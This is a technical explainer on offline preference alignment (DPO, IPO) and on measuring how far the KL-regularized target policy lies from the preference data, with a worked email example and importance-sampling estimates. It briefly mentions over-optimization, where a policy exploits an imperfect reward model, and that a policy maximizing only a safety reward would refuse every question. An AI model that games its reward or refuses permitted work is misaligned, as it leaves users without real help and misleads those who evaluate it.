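# Distance between the target policy and the offline data as a predictor of alignment failure

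## Offline alignment, its target policy and its data

Offline alignment trains a language model on a fixed collection of responses that people, or other models, have already compared. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on sample answers until it follows instructions, and then use comparisons to push it towards the answers people like better. The best-known offline method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It appeals to developers largely for practical reasons, since they need no separate reward model and generate no new text during training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

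DPO's target is a model that one can write as a formula before training starts. The dataset does not appear in that formula, but it is the only evidence of people's preferences used in training, and its responses may be quite unlike those the target would produce. Several research groups suspect that this difference explains some of the failures of offline training.

### From comparisons to rewards

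To create each record in a preference dataset, someone takes a prompt, obtains two responses to it, and asks a judge which is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason for the delay. The other tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to cope. The judge picks the first, and the record now holds the prompt $x$, the preferred or "winning" response $y_w$ and the rejected or "losing" response $y_l$. According to Lambert, the judge in most of the popular datasets for offline methods is a strong model that rates the outputs of other models.

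Such a label gives an order and no magnitude. To get from orders to a measure of quality, researchers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

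Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each reward with a random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and prefers the response with the larger perceived reward. Adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine differences between rewards. The model also excludes circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

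Fitting a reward model means searching for the function $r$ that makes the recorded labels most probable.

### The target policy

A language model gives every possible response to a prompt a probability, and in this role researchers call it a policy, written $\pi(y|x)$. The policy from which alignment training starts is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Alignment training then seeks a policy that earns a high reward and stays near the reference:

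$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the mean of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a policy that only maximized a safety reward would tend to refuse every question. The rewards that developers can fit are also imperfect, and an unconstrained policy will exploit the imperfections.

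The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the target policy, when $r$ is the true reward. It takes the reference policy, multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. The proof is short, and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set it out in an appendix. Divide $J$ by $\beta$, gather everything under one logarithm, and the objective for a single prompt becomes

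$$J(\pi)/\beta = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore scores below the target $\pi^*$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$.

To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose the reference policy answers the student in only three ways: the brush-off 90 percent of the time, the polite apology 9 percent, and a polite apology that names a new date 1 percent. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the target produces the brush-off 74 percent of the time and the dated apology only 6 percent. With $\beta = 0.25$, the brush-off falls below 3 percent and the dated apology rises to 84 percent. Lowering $\beta$ moves the target away from the reference policy quickly because $\beta$ is inside an exponential.

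### How DPO and IPO aim at it

The older route to the target has two stages. A developer fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it, most often with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. DPO reaches for the same target in one stage, by reading the solution backwards. Take logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

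$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, and in that difference the two $Z$ terms cancel. What remains is the probability of a label, expressed through policies alone. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, maximize the probability of the recorded labels, and the DPO loss follows:

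$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

The expectation is an average over the pairs in the dataset, and $\ell_\theta(y)$ is the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the two models. Each update raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, and the update is stronger where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly.

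The loss depends on the policy only through the probabilities of responses that occur in the data. Training also changes the probabilities of responses that occur in no pair, since probabilities must sum to one and all responses share the same network weights, but no label determines whether those probabilities rise or fall. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the loss in its idealized form, with unlimited pairs drawn from a data distribution $\mu$, which determines how often each comparison appears. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\mu$ gives some probability to everything the reference policy can produce, the best policy under this idealized loss is $\pi^*$ for any such $\mu$. With a finite dataset, the choice of $\mu$ matters. In the email example, a developer who samples 100 pairs from the reference policy will see the dated apology in about two of them. At $\beta = 0.25$, the target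 policy gives most of its probability to that response, so the dataset has little coverage of what the target usually produces. The same 100 pairs cover the target much better at $\beta = 1$.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, starts from a worry about labels that are too clean. If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the Bradley-Terry model demands an infinite difference in reward, and the pull towards the reference policy loses its force. IPO replaces the logarithm with a squared error:

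$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Each pair thus gets the same finite margin, $1/(2\beta)$, however strong the true preference is. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this makes the training signal too strong for close pairs and too weak for easy ones.

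IPO also has a slightly different target, because it replaces the reward in the formula for $\pi^*$ with the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from $\mu$. Changing the dataset can therefore change IPO's target as well as the evidence about it, whereas DPO's target stays the same under the conditions above. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) accordingly treats the sampling distribution and the reference policy as two separate inputs to IPO. Notation differs between the papers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$, Xiong and colleagues write $\eta$, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.

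### Offline, online and repeated rounds

Offline training uses a dataset fixed before the first update, while online training updates the model on new responses it generates as it learns. The two can otherwise be identical. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) run both with the same IPO loss and change only the source of the responses.

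Online training produces new responses that need scores, but it usually adds no new human judgement. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the developer fits a reward model to a fixed offline dataset and then uses it to score everything the policy generates. Tang and colleagues stress how much this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner receives the true reward, such as the actual score in a game. Because online and offline methods start from the same comparisons, it is not obvious that online training should have an advantage, although it often does better in practice. Badly placed data is also a problem for online methods. A reward model fitted to 100 pairs that include only two dated apologies has to extrapolate when the policy starts producing dated apologies all the time.

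Developers get fresh human judgements by working in repeated rounds. In each round they train a model, sample responses from it, have people label them and add the labels to the training data for the next round. Xiong and colleagues note that the teams behind Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 typically did this every week. The Llama 2 team began with 1.5 million openly available comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. Training may be entirely offline within a round, but the data distribution shifts between rounds, roughly following the model.

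Responses are on-policy if they were sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they came from any other source. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this distinction from the question of whether the dataset is fixed. For example, a fixed dataset sampled from the reference policy is on-policy at the first update and becomes less so with each later one. A dataset updated every week with newly labelled responses from another company's model would be off-policy from the start, even though it isn't fixed.

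### Four distributions and the gaps between them

Four distributions over responses are now in play, and a developer knows them unequally well.

| Distribution | Where it comes from | Can the developer compute its probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | The model at the start of alignment training | Yes |
| Data distribution, $\mu$ | Whatever wrote the responses in the dataset | Only with access to the models that wrote them |
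| Target policy, $\pi^*$ | The reference policy, the true reward and $\beta$ | No, because the true reward is unknown |
| Learned policy | The end of training | Yes |

Lambert reports, for example, that the teams behind two open models, Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) and SmolLM 3 (Hugging Face), built preference pairs from two models in Alibaba's Qwen family. The chosen response came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. For Olmo, the reference policy is the fine-tuned Olmo model at the start of the preference stage, and the learned policy is the Olmo model at the end of that stage. The data distribution is a mixture of the two Qwen models' outputs, whereas theory usually assumes that both responses come from the same $\mu$. The target policy is the starting Olmo model with its probabilities reweighted by the true reward, so its definition does not involve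 Qwen.

The target-data distance is the gap between $\pi^*$ and $\mu$. Here, it is how far an ideally aligned Olmo's responses would differ from those the two Qwen models wrote. Researchers measure it in several formal ways, which can give conflicting results.

Drift is how far Olmo's learned policy has moved from the reference policy. It is usually measured by the KL divergence, which Tang and colleagues treat as a budget that training uses up. Drift is zero at the start of every run, whatever the data.

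Data-model mismatch is how unlikely the dataset's responses are under the model being trained. Qwen's phrasing, for example, may be improbable under Olmo at first and become more or less so as Olmo's weights change. A developer can compute this mismatch from the dataset and the model alone.

These gaps are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide in the simplest theoretical setting, where the reference policy wrote the data. Mismatch then begins at zero, and the target-data distance equals the distance from target to reference, so a run that hits the target drifts by exactly that amount. Song and colleagues adopt this setting for part of their analysis. The distances no longer match in this way when another model writes the data. If a stronger model supplies the answers for the student with the late assignment and nearly always names a new date, its text is far from what the reference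 policy would write, so mismatch is high. But with $\beta = 0.25$ the dataset is close to the target, which also favours the dated apology. With $\beta = 1$ the same dataset is far from both the target and the reference policy.

Developers often want to reuse a public dataset when the model that generated it is unavailable. For this version of the problem, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends fine-tuning on the preferred responses first and using the result as the reference policy. This brings the reference policy closer to the data. It also moves the target policy, which is a reweighted copy of the reference.

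### Three ways to fail

"Failure" covers at least three different outcomes in this literature, and a predictor of one need not predict the others.

Xiong and colleagues measure how far a run falls short of its target as $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, and most proofs bound some version of this shortfall. In the email example with $\beta = 0.25$, the reference policy scores 0.11 on $J$ and the target scores 0.89, so a run that ends at 0.5 has improved on the reference but still has a shortfall of 0.39. Shortfall is the cleanest notion of failure but the hardest to observe, because it depends on the true reward. In practice, researchers can compute it only in artificial settings where they have chosen the reward themselves. Comparing shortfalls across values of $\beta$ also requires care, because each $\beta$ defines a different target and scale.

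A run over-optimizes when true quality rises, peaks and then declines while the training objective keeps improving. The run can still finish with much higher true quality than it started with. Tang and colleagues look for over-optimization by plotting a model's win rate against drift, using a "golden" preference model as a stand-in for the truth. Xiong and colleagues sketch a mechanism in which the fitted reward agrees with the true one on responses like those in the data, but this agreement breaks down as the policy moves to responses the data lack.

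The clearest failure is a trained model that performs worse than the starting model. This can happen without an earlier peak, if performance declines from the first update. Practitioners care about this outcome most, and it is also the easiest to check because a judge can compare the two models directly.

When the target policy lies far from the data, we might expect trouble because the responses most probable under it have the fewest labels. But distance may matter less because language models generalize, and a comparison between two responses shifts the probabilities of many others, perhaps in the right direction. Can a developer use the distance between target and data to predict which runs will fall short, over-optimize or end below their starting point, and does it predict them better than drift or data-model mismatch, which are much easier to measure?

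## Measures of the distance and how to estimate them

The usual measures of target-data distance all start from one ratio, the probability of a response under the target policy divided by its probability under the data distribution:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the response is as common in the data as in the target's output, and a ratio of 1,000 means it is a thousand times rarer in the data. The measures differ in how they combine the ratios for all possible responses into one number. Which of two datasets is closer to the target can depend on the measure used.

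A harder version of the email example shows the differences, with a reference policy that gives the brush-off 90 percent of the time, a plain apology 9.9 percent and an apology with a new date only 0.1 percent. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. We assume for now that the reference policy also wrote the data, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the table, each product is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and dividing the products by their sum $Z$ gives $\pi^*$.

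| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $r$ | Product, $\beta=1$ | $\pi^*$ | Ratio | Product, $\beta=0.25$ | $\pi^*$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush-off | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.757 | 0.84 | 0.900 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Plain apology | 0.099 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.226 | 2.29 | 5.405 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| Dated apology | 0.001 | 3 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 16.9 | 162.755 | 0.963 | 963 |
| Sum ($Z$ for the products) | 1 | | 1.189 | 1 | | 169.060 | 1 | |

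At $\beta = 0.25$, the dated apology makes up 96 percent of the target's output. A developer who draws 2,000 responses from the reference policy, enough for 1,000 pairs, will see it twice on average. About one in seven such datasets will not contain it.

### KL divergence in its two directions

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\mu)$ is the average of $\log w$ over responses drawn from the target. With natural logarithms, the three responses contribute

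$$0.757\log 0.841 + 0.226\log 2.286 + 0.017\log 16.89 = -0.131 + 0.187 + 0.048 = 0.104$$

at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.25$ the contributions are $-0.027$, $-0.036$ and $6.614$, which sum to 6.55. Nearly all of that comes from the dated apology, which the target favours and the data lack.

Swapping the two distributions gives $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi^*)$, an average over responses drawn from the data. It also rises as $\beta$ falls, from 0.07 to 4.72, but for a different reason. The brush-off contributes 4.62 of the 4.72 because it is common in the data and nearly absent from the target. The dated apology contributes $-0.007$. This direction therefore measures how much of the data is unlikely under the target, and it is almost unaffected by what the data are missing. If the dated apology never occurred in the data, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\mu)$ would be infinite while $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi^*)$ would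 hardly change.

Estimating the two directions also requires different samples. Song and colleagues point out that averaging over a policy requires fresh samples from it, whereas averaging over its reference needs only samples that may already exist. The same reasoning applies to the target policy and the offline data, so the more informative direction, which averages over the target, is harder to estimate.

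### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The strictest measure is the largest ratio over all responses, which is 17 at $\beta = 1$ and 963 at $\beta = 0.25$. It ignores how often the target produces that response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that for a target of this form, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the ratio to the reference policy can reach about $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. In the example, that limit is 20 at $\beta = 1$ and about 163,000 at $\beta = 0.25$. The ratio at $\beta = 0.25$ reaches only 963 because no probability can exceed 1, so a response with reference probability 0.001 cannot have a ratio above 1,000.

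These figures measure single-policy coverage, with the target as the policy. All-policy coverage is the largest ratio any candidate policy could have. In the example it is 1,000, whatever the value of $\beta$, because the candidates include a policy that always gives the dated apology. For a language model with long responses and no restriction on the candidates, it is extremely large, because some response will always be extremely unlikely under the data. Song and colleagues define an intermediate version that includes only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. In the example, the largest ratio among policies within 0.10 of the reference is just under 40, compared with 17 for the target.

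That number is small only because the reference policy gives the dated apology a probability as high as one in a thousand. A response with probability $p$ under a policy adds $p\log w$ to the KL divergence, so a rare response can add little even when $w$ is enormous. Song and colleagues observe that a policy with KL divergence $\varepsilon$ can have a ratio as large as $\exp(\varepsilon/p)$.

Suppose a different model wrote the data, and it behaves like the reference policy except that it gives the dated apology once in a hundred million responses. The target at $\beta = 1$ still gives that apology 1.7 percent of the time, so the largest ratio rises from 17 to about 1.7 million, while the KL divergence rises only from 0.10 to 0.30.

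The average ratio lies between these extremes. It is the mean of $w$ over the target's responses:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^*\|\mu),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, the mean of $(w-1)^2$ over responses drawn from the data. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half into their definition of $\chi^2$, so in their notation $C = 1 + 2\chi^2$.) In the example $C$ is 1.44 at $\beta = 1$ and 927 at $\beta = 0.25$. With the data from the other model it is about 28,500, even though the KL divergence is only 0.30. In general $\exp(\mathrm{KL}) \le C \le \max w$, and the three can be close together, as at $\beta = 0.25$ (699, 927 and 963), or orders of magnitude apart.

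Huang and colleagues prefer the average ratio $C$ because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the data to another policy. If a fitted reward $\hat r$ has a root-mean-square error of $e$ on responses like those in the data, its mean absolute error on the target's responses is at most $e\sqrt{C}$. The multiplier $\sqrt{C}$ is 1.2 at $\beta = 1$ and 30 at $\beta = 0.25$. The bound can be nearly exact. For example, a reward model that is perfect on the two common responses but wrong by 3 on the dated apology has an error of 0.095 on the data and 2.9 on the target at $\beta = 0.25$.

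### Coverage of features

All the measures so far treat each response separately, as if labels on one gave no information about another. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each response by a list of numerical features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Its measure is the smallest number $C_\phi$ such that, for every weighted combination of the features, the variance under the target is at most $C_\phi$ times the variance under the data. This number never exceeds the largest ratio and may be far smaller.

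Suppose the reward in the example increases linearly with a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 3. The feature's variance is 0.098 in the data, 0.302 under the target at $\beta = 1$ and 0.169 under the target at $\beta = 0.25$. Feature-level coverage is therefore 3.1 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.7 at $\beta = 0.25$. By this measure the target with the smaller $\beta$ is better covered, although its largest ratio is 963. Comparisons between brush-offs and plain apologies are enough to find the slope of the line, and the slope gives the reward of the dated apology even with no examples of one.

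This only works if the line is correct. If each response has its own feature, nothing carries over from one response to another, and the figures become 17 and 36. Real language models presumably fall between these two cases, but nobody can write down the right features in advance. Feature-level coverage is useful mainly as a warning that the ratios can overstate the distance when a model generalizes well.

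### The coverage profile

Where the KL divergence averages $\log w$, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, look at its tail. Their coverage profile, written here with the target and the data distribution in the two places, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi^*\|\mu) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of the target policy's output that is at least $N$ times rarer in the data than under the target policy. Smaller values mean better coverage, and $N$ corresponds roughly to the number of draws one can make from $\mu$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the profile is 24 percent at $N = 2$, 1.7 percent at $N = 10$ and zero at $N = 100$. With $\beta = 0.25$, it is still 96 percent at $N = 100$.

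| Measure | $\beta = 1$, data from the reference | $\beta = 0.25$, data from the reference | $\beta = 1$, dated apology almost absent from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\mu)$ | 0.10 | 6.55 | 0.30 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi^*)$ | 0.07 | 4.72 | 0.08 |
| Largest ratio | 17 | 963 | 1.7 million |
| Average ratio | 1.44 | 927 | 28,500 |
| Feature-level coverage (one feature) | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
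| Coverage profile at $N=100$ | 0 | 96% | 1.7% |

The case in the last column is by far the worst when measured by the largest or the average ratio. It looks fairly harmless when measured by the KL divergence or the coverage profile, since the data support 98 percent of what the target policy does. The second assessment seems better for average quality, but it would be wrong for a developer worried about a rare, catastrophic response, for whom the largest ratio is the right measure.

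The KL divergence gives a loose upper bound on the profile. Chen and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$ for $N \ge e$. At $\beta = 1$ and $N = 10$, the bound is 8 percent and the true value is 1.7 percent. At $\beta = 0.25$ and $N = 100$, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

Chen and colleagues also compared the coverage profile with the KL divergence by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. The dataset had two classes of graph, one more common than the other. The KL divergence from the data distribution to the model fell throughout training. The coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, because the model kept improving on the common class at the expense of the rare one. They then checked how well each measure predicted the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts matched the right path. The two did about equally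 well for small $N$, and the profile did better for large $N$.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict in another graph task. Ordinary fine-tuning had the best accuracy on a single attempt and the lowest cross-entropy (the average of $-\log \pi(y|x)$ over the training responses). Three variants that stopped training on responses the model had already learned had higher cross-entropy but were much more likely to succeed within eight attempts. Both experiments examine how well a model covers its training data, so they support the profile as a measure but don't show how preference training behaves when the data cover the target poorly.

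### Estimating the distance by reweighting

A developer can easily estimate drift by sampling responses from the learned policy, computing each one's probability under both models, and averaging the log ratios. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this plain average alongside alternatives with lower variance. Developers can't do the same for the target policy because nobody has a model of it to sample from.

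The standard way round this is to put a learned reward $\hat r$ in place of the unknown true one and to reweight samples from the reference policy. When the reference policy wrote the data, $\log w$ equals $r/\beta - \log Z$, and averaging over the target gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta} - \log Z, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big].$$

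*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same identity. In the example with $\beta = 0.25$, the target's mean reward is 2.920, so the KL divergence is $11.680 - 5.130 = 6.550$, which agrees with the direct sum.

Both quantities on the right can be estimated by sampling only from the reference policy. Suppose we draw $n$ responses for a prompt, score each with $\hat r$, and give it the weight $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. The mean weight estimates $Z$, and the weighted average of the scores estimates the target's mean reward. The mean of the squared weights divided by the square of the mean weight estimates the average ratio, and the share of total weight on responses whose weight is at least $N$ times the mean estimates the coverage profile. The largest ratio can't be estimated reliably this way, because the sample may miss the responses where the ratio is highest.

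This technique is called importance sampling, and a few draws can greatly change its estimate. For example, with a perfect reward model, $\beta = 0.25$ and 2,000 draws from the reference policy, the estimated KL divergence is 6.55 if the dated apology appears twice, as expected. The estimate is 6.03 if the apology appears four times and 1.59 if it does not appear at all.

### How many samples are enough

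Statisticians summarize the problem with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates effective sample size to the chi-squared divergence. At $\beta = 1$, 2,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 1,390. At $\beta = 0.25$ it falls to 2.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the two dated apologies.

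The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the distance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}))$ samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that $\log w$ stays close to its mean over the target's responses. The estimate of $Z$ is likely to be badly off with many fewer samples, while the reweighted average of any well-behaved quantity is accurate with many more. They also treat separately the case of a distribution reweighted by the exponential of a score, which is the form of $\pi^*$. Their formula for the exponent in that case is the identity above in other notation.

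In the example, $\exp(6.55)$ is about 700. That is a reasonable order of magnitude for the number of draws, since the dated apology appears on average once in 1,000, but it is not a safe number. The standard deviation of $\log w$ at $\beta = 0.25$ is 1.6, which corresponds to a factor of about five in either direction. Even with 2,000 draws, there is a one-in-seven chance that the dated apology never appears.

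*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for reweighting to succeed on a sequence of increasingly hard problems with growing samples. Reweighting succeeds if and only if the importance weight $w$ divided by the sample size $n$ shrinks to zero in probability for responses drawn from the target. Equivalently, the coverage profile must vanish at every fixed fraction of $n$. Success therefore depends on the tail of the ratios, and the KL divergence is only a guide to that tail.

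The developer often cannot tell from the weights that the sample is too small. The unlucky sample without a dated apology has an effective sample size of 269, which looks far more reassuring than the 2.2 of the sample that contains two. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general result of this kind for the most common check, which estimates the variance from the sample itself. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the check will very probably pass, however far apart the two distributions are. In one of their simulations, they draw from 100 tosses of a fair coin to study a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, and the estimated error stays low while the true error is large.

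They suggest instead using the share of the total weight held by the heaviest draw, averaged over many repeated samples. One sample can still mislead, since this share is 0.4 percent in the unlucky sample, below their proposed threshold of 1 percent. Repeating the sampling would reveal the problem here, because most batches of 2,000 contain a dated apology, which then dominates the total weight. But they also construct a case where the decisive response is so rare that hardly any batch includes it, and their check fails there too.

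An estimate of the KL divergence made with normalized weights also cannot exceed $\log n$, the value it reaches when one draw holds all the weight. With 2,000 draws, this limit is 7.6. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses the same quantity to define another effective sample size, $n/\exp(\mathrm{KL})$, with the KL divergence taken from the observed weights to equal weights. When this effective sample size is near 1, the true distance may be anything above $\log n$.

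### Sampling from a closer policy

A developer can make the distance smaller by drawing from a policy nearer the target and correcting the weights for the change. If the draws come from a policy $q$, each weight becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(\hat r/\beta)/q(y|x)$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses this correction to estimate $\log Z$ from responses the model already generates during training. In the example, where the target has $\beta = 0.25$, a developer could draw from the target for $\beta = 1$. That policy gives the dated apology about 34 times in 2,000 draws, and the effective sample size would rise from 2.2 to 36.

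But someone has to train the closer policy first. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) instead uses policies already trained on other rewards. It takes a small set of samples from the reference policy, or from the existing policies if these lie far from it. It scores the samples with the new reward and finds the combination of existing policies that best reproduces the scores. It then multiplies the policies together, token by token, to approximate the target without further training. When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, this recovered most of the reward gain of reinforcement learning. To decide when to trust the result, Hamidieh and colleagues check how much of the variation in the new reward the existing policies explain on held-out samples. They call this a coverage score, but it measures coverage by a set of trained policies, not by a preference dataset.

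### The circularity of a learned reward

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect reward model. In practice, the developer fits the reward model to the same dataset whose distance from the target policy is being estimated. The estimate therefore relies on scores for responses that are not in the data. Huang and colleagues blame these unreliable scores for over-optimization.

With 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, the reward for the dated apology is estimated from about two comparisons. If both are against brush-offs, there is a 91 percent chance that the dated apology wins both, and then its best-fitting reward, if fitted separately, is infinite. There is a 9 percent chance that it wins one and loses one, and then its fitted reward equals the brush-off's. A real reward model also generalizes from other responses, so it will do better than this, but it is hard to tell from the data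 how much better.

The effect of reward model error on the estimated KL divergence depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reward model scores the dated apology at 2 instead of 3 and is otherwise exact. At $\beta = 1$ the estimate drops from 0.10 to 0.08, which hardly matters. At $\beta = 0.25$ it drops from 6.55 to 2.67, and the dated apology's share of the estimated target falls from 96 to 32 percent. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy when the distance is large, which is when a warning would be most useful. Drawing more samples from the reference policy does not correct this, because the error is in the scores.

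Errors in the reward model's scale have the same effect. The target's formula depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward difference by four produces the same target as dividing $\beta$ by four. A reward model that ranks responses correctly can therefore still give the wrong distance.

The reward model can also err in the other direction and give a high score to a rare, poor response. The estimated target then lies far from the data, while the true target may be close. This estimate is wrong about $\pi^*$ but may still be useful, because a policy optimized against that reward model would shift toward the same poor response.

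### Other writers and longer responses

If another model or a group of people wrote the data, the log ratio has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = \left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)\right] + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

The bracket is the distance from the reference policy to the target, and the last term corrects for the responses having come from a source other than the reference policy. Kim and colleagues make a corresponding change in their theory, replacing coverage by the starting policy with coverage by the model that supplied the responses. To compute the correction, the developer must know each response's probability under its source, which is feasible if the source is an open model and the prompts and sampling settings are known. Chen and colleagues note that the KL divergence and the coverage profile cannot in general be estimated when the source's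 probabilities are unknown, and that learning from a teacher model with visible probabilities is an exception.

The correction can also shrink the distance, for example when a stronger model writes the data. Suppose that model produces the brush-off 30 percent of the time, the plain apology 20 percent and the dated apology 50 percent. The KL divergence from the target at $\beta = 0.25$ to these data is 0.55, compared with 6.55 for data from the reference policy.

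Long responses make the correction term hard to handle. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a language model generates, so small differences compound. If the reference policy gives every token 2 percent more probability than the source does, the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two is 2.7 after 50 tokens and about 20,000 after 500. In their graph task, Chen and colleagues found that the trained model's KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile at the end of training did not change with path length. That result concerns models trained to imitate their data, and a steady 2 percent difference at every token would raise the coverage profile as well.

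The bracketed part, by contrast, depends on the reward of the whole response, so if rewards stay within a fixed range, it does too, however long the response is. When the reference policy wrote the data, length alone therefore doesn't move the target further from the data. Drift and data-model mismatch have no such limit, which is one reason a large value of either need not mean a large target-data distance.

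### Proxies that a developer can compute

The easiest substitute to obtain is the log-likelihood of the data under the reference policy. The developer runs each response in the dataset through the model and averages $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which gives the cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues describe cross-entropy as an upper bound on the KL divergence from the data distribution to a model, and say it can be estimated without knowing the data distribution's probabilities. Cross-entropy exceeds the KL divergence by the entropy of the data distribution, which measures how varied its responses are.

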